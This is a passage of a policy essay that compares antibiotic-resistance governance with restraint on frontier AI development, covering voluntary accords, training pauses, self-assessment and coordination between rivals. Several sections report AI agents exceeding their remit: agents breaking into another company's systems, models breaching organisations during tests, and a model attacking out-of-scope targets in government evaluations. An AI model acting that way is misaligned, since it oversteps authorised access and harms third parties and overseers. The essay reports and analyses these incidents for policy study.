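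Dasdan draws the opposite conclusion from the same shared danger, arguing that everyone would be better off slowing down together because a catastrophe would hurt even the winner of the race. The two arguments are about different questions. Each of the 100 farms in the example keeps using antibiotics because it bears only 1% of the harm it causes. A developer who would die in a catastrophe has a great deal to lose, but so does everyone else, so the developer still bears only a tiny share of the total harm.

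The developer's choice depends on whether the personal risk outweighs the gain, and competition makes that less likely. If a rival is about to build a similar model anyway, holding back removes only the extra risk the developer would have added, while falling slightly behind could mean bankruptcy instead of huge profits. The critic accepted that competition speeds up development, but doubted that the pace was much faster than would be best for society.

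The critic also argued that companies that felt trapped would be lobbying for rules that slow everyone down. In 2025 the critic knew of none that were, but the heads of some leading developers have since called for a slower pace. These calls are weak evidence of a trap, because a company might also want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

A separate objection to the comparison is that AI doesn't use up a shared resource. Garrido-Merchán treats parts of AI as a commons, including data, computing power and energy. Two groups can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, and although copying a dataset leaves the original intact, somebody has to pay to store and maintain it. But these are shared resources for building AI, and managing them well could make it easier to build more. Safety from dangerous models is closer to a public good, since one person's safety doesn't reduce another's.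 The reasons for free riding can be the same for a commons and a public good, so the label matters little as long as nobody assumes that remedies for an overgrazed pasture will work for AI.

### What an analogy can do

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, as when researchers adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival states might deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. It can also help people avoid past mistakes, such as those of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. And it can widen the range of policies that people take seriously, since governments once discussed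 handing control of a decisive technology to an international body.

None of these uses requires a policy that can be copied, and differences can also be informative. England sent letters to the fifth of medical practices that prescribed the most antibiotics, which worked because there were thousands of practices to compare. A regulator overseeing only a handful of AI developers would need another method.

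Hatz also notes that arguments from history are limited because nobody can rerun the past to see what a different policy would have done, and the nuclear age happened only once. The antibiotic record is somewhat better, because Denmark, China, Britain and the United States tried different policies at different times. Comparing these policies can show which worked better for antibiotics, but not whether the same ranking would hold for AI, which companies are still inventing.

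## What does the antibiotic record predict for restraint on AI?

The antibiotic record suggests six predictions about restraint on AI. Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the prediction about visible shocks best. The prediction about activity shifting to rivals remains largely untested, because no leading developer has yet held back for long.

### 1. Declarations come before money and enforcement

Governments promised at the United Nations in 2016 to act on AMR, but eight years later only 18 countries had a specific budget provision for their national plans. Agreements on AI have begun in much the same way. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*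 (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

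Deadlines followed two months later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim to" meet by then. This is quick compared with the response to AMR, but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

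The UN's scientific panel on AI has also moved faster than its AMR counterpart, which experts proposed in 2019 but which had not started work by November 2026. The General Assembly created the AI panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel published a preliminary report by July, and its full report is due in 2027. One reason it moved faster is that the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, while the plans for the AMR panel needed broad agreement. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, cast one of the two opposing votes (AP, 2026). The panel can advise governments but has no power over them. It warned in its preliminary report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

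The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but outsiders would find that promise very hard to check.

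An agreement that had inspectors, a budget and penalties from the start would count against this prediction. More than 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, have proposed something close to that, with mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee the most capable models (IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*).

### 2. Rules hold where one authority controls the market and can measure use

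China could quickly end the use of colistin as a growth promoter because one ministry controlled veterinary drugs, and Denmark could find heavy users because it recorded what each farm received. The European Union similarly controls which AI systems companies may sell in Europe, but it is less able to measure what those systems do. Its AI Act of 2024 set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Lawmakers have since postponed those duties by 12 to 16 months, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

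The EU AI Act already imposes duties on the makers of large general-purpose models. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act was enough to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A serious incident would test that claim, because officials would need the developer's internal records to work out what had happened.

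No authority in the United States has undisputed control over AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them, Lautier explains in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the Justice Department defeated such laws before Congress passed a replacement, the voluntary accord would be the main remaining restraint on developers.

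The prediction would be wrong if the accord changed companies' behaviour as much as Europe's binding rules did. That could happen, since British farmers cut their antibiotic use by more than half largely through voluntary targets. It would also be wrong if developers routinely ignored binding rules even where officials had good information.

### 3. Narrow limits invite relabelling

American farmers who could no longer add an antibiotic to feed to promote growth could still add the same drug to the same feed to prevent disease. An AI company that announces a pause likewise decides which work the pause covers. Several of the pauses in 2026 involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Associated Press and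 the Press Trust of India.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | "Deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
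| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |

Only OpenAI can decide which training is for deployment and which is for research, and the same run could serve both purposes. Its September pause was harder to get around because it covered any work with tools, "defined broadly". But OpenAI still decides which of its models count as the most capable. There is no public evidence that either company relabelled work to continue it during a pause, though outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

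Danger thresholds raise a similar problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) warns that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements may be right, depending largely on how Anthropic defines the threshold. OpenAI did declare that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It responded by reserving the most dangerous abilities for a small group of testers, but still began releasing the model two days after the declaration.

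Government definitions could create loopholes too. In a September order, Trump asked officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If later laws rely on that definition, developers will have reason to argue that their models fall just outside it.

The prediction would be wrong about a particular pause if an outside investigator found from training records that the company had stopped the risky work, as promised, and had not expanded similar work under another name.

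### 4. Restraint by some shifts activity to others

The antibiotic evidence for this prediction is mixed. Danish farmers bought more tylosin after Denmark banned avoparcin, but there is little sign that farms moved abroad to escape European rules.

Computing power seems to move more easily than pig farms. American rules bar China from buying the most advanced chips, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Chinese companies could now look for data centres in countries the rule doesn't cover. But renting abroad is a response to limits that the United States imposed on China, so it doesn't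 show what would happen if American developers held themselves back.

How long the leading AI developers could pause before rivals caught up depends partly on how far behind those rivals are. In September, Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index run by the research company Artificial Analysis, ahead of the other leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. The gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. But if the followers were eight months behind and kept advancing at the leaders' usual speed, they would catch up eight months into a pause. If they learn a lot from the leaders' models and published methods, a pause might halve their speed, and catching up would take 16 months.

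The pauses of 2026 were too short or too limited to test this prediction. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident that led OpenAI to pause, but it must have begun developing the model long before. The prediction would be wrong if the leading American companies paused for six months or more and their lead over the followers didn't shrink.

### 5. Self-assessment flatters

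Governments grade their own progress on AMR in the TrACSS survey, and nobody verifies the answers. AI companies also test their own models and publish the results. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the model scored 99.9% with software features OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup for comparing models.

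That example concerns ability, which a company wants to advertise. On safety, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model tampered with software, without being asked, to attack targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The result is a good argument for outside testing. It would be evidence that OpenAI flatters its own models only if the company had run a comparable test and reported a lower figure.

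Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. That disclosure was more candid than many governments' answers about their antibiotic laws. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The accord's auditors may not settle whether companies tend to understate risks. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. To refute the prediction, evaluators who were free to publish would have to find, over many model releases, that companies overstated risks about as often as they understated them.

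### 6. A visible shock brings fast, narrow action

China announced its ban on colistin as a growth promoter eight months after researchers reported the colistin-resistance gene *mcr-1*, and the full ban took effect nine months later. OpenAI moved faster, announcing its first training pause on 18 August 2026, 29 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Much of what followed aimed to prevent the same kind of accident. In the accord, companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the December milestones cover the same issue. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cybersecurity skills. They wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first (Report). Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised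 access to computer systems to be a likely trigger for the US–China alert channel.

The attack doesn't explain everything, because a month earlier, in June, Trump had already ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which counts slightly against the prediction, though it only calls for companies to monitor them. Binding limits on a danger that hasn't yet caused a visible accident would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

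### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Tyson Foods had similarly weakened its promise about antibiotics in chicken. But Anthropic still stopped some training in the summer of 2026.

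A promise that depends on what others do can last longer than an unconditional one. In Chassang's simulated farms, sharing held up best among agents that applied their rules strictly only while most others were sharing. Chassang suggests the same may be true of firms and governments in international agreements, because those that hold back whatever others do may lose out to rivals and disappear.

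Anthropic's condition, by contrast, depends on the company's lead rather than on whether its rivals hold back. If two companies with such a rule were level, neither would pause, even if both wanted to. A promise to pause if the other did would avoid that problem, but each company would need a way to check on the other. The agents in Chassang's simulation could do this by reading one another's principles.

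In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Elon Musk also backed the call to slow down. Evaluators could supply the information that a conditional pause requires, though they wouldn't slow anyone by themselves. A real test would come if one company slowed down and the others had to decide whether to follow.

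### The case for pressing ahead

Trump's main argument is that China will build whatever the United States doesn't. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS in November, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. By November he said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the country in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

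The worry about falling behind is a reasonable argument against holding back alone, and farmers give the same reason for not giving up antibiotics alone. It doesn't count against an agreement that also binds China. Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong as stated, because China regulates some AI services, including humanlike chatbots. He could accurately say, though, that those rules don't limit the training of more capable models. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It would take little to find out whether Xi would accept specific limits.

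Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. He also welcomed the accord, whose signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This approach works well when the company that takes a risk also suffers the harm, but the harm can fall on other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

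### Do few developers and scarce chips make agreement easier?

The White House could gather the heads of six leading AI companies to sign a page of commitments, but nobody could do the same with the world's farmers and doctors. Dasdan cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage shared resources when groups are small, boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another and penalties increase with repeated offences. The leading AI developers are a small group, and chip counts would give them a way to monitor large training runs, but they have not agreed on penalties.

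Repeated dealings can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two developers each earn 3 a year while both hold back. If one cheats, it earns 5 a year until the other finds out. Then both race and earn 1 a year each. If cheating goes unnoticed for one year, the cheater gains 2 in that year and loses 2 in every later year. Holding back is then the better choice for a developer that values next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. If detection takes two years, it must value them at least about 71% as much. Inspectors who count chips could therefore help an agreement last by detecting cheating sooner. But if a two-year lead were enough to win the race for good, the other developer could no longer punish the cheating, and the agreement would probably fail.

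Dasdan thinks coordination on AI will be harder than past arms control, and points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. Countries already at war have far less reason to cooperate than companies that meet regularly, so this is weak evidence about AI developers. Dasdan also wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses were not happening. Several did happen in 2026, but each company paused on its own, without a joint agreement.

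The scarcity of chips may not remain an advantage for long. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, while China tries to build its own. He thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. American officials can count the chips the United States exports, but would need China's cooperation to count the ones it makes itself.
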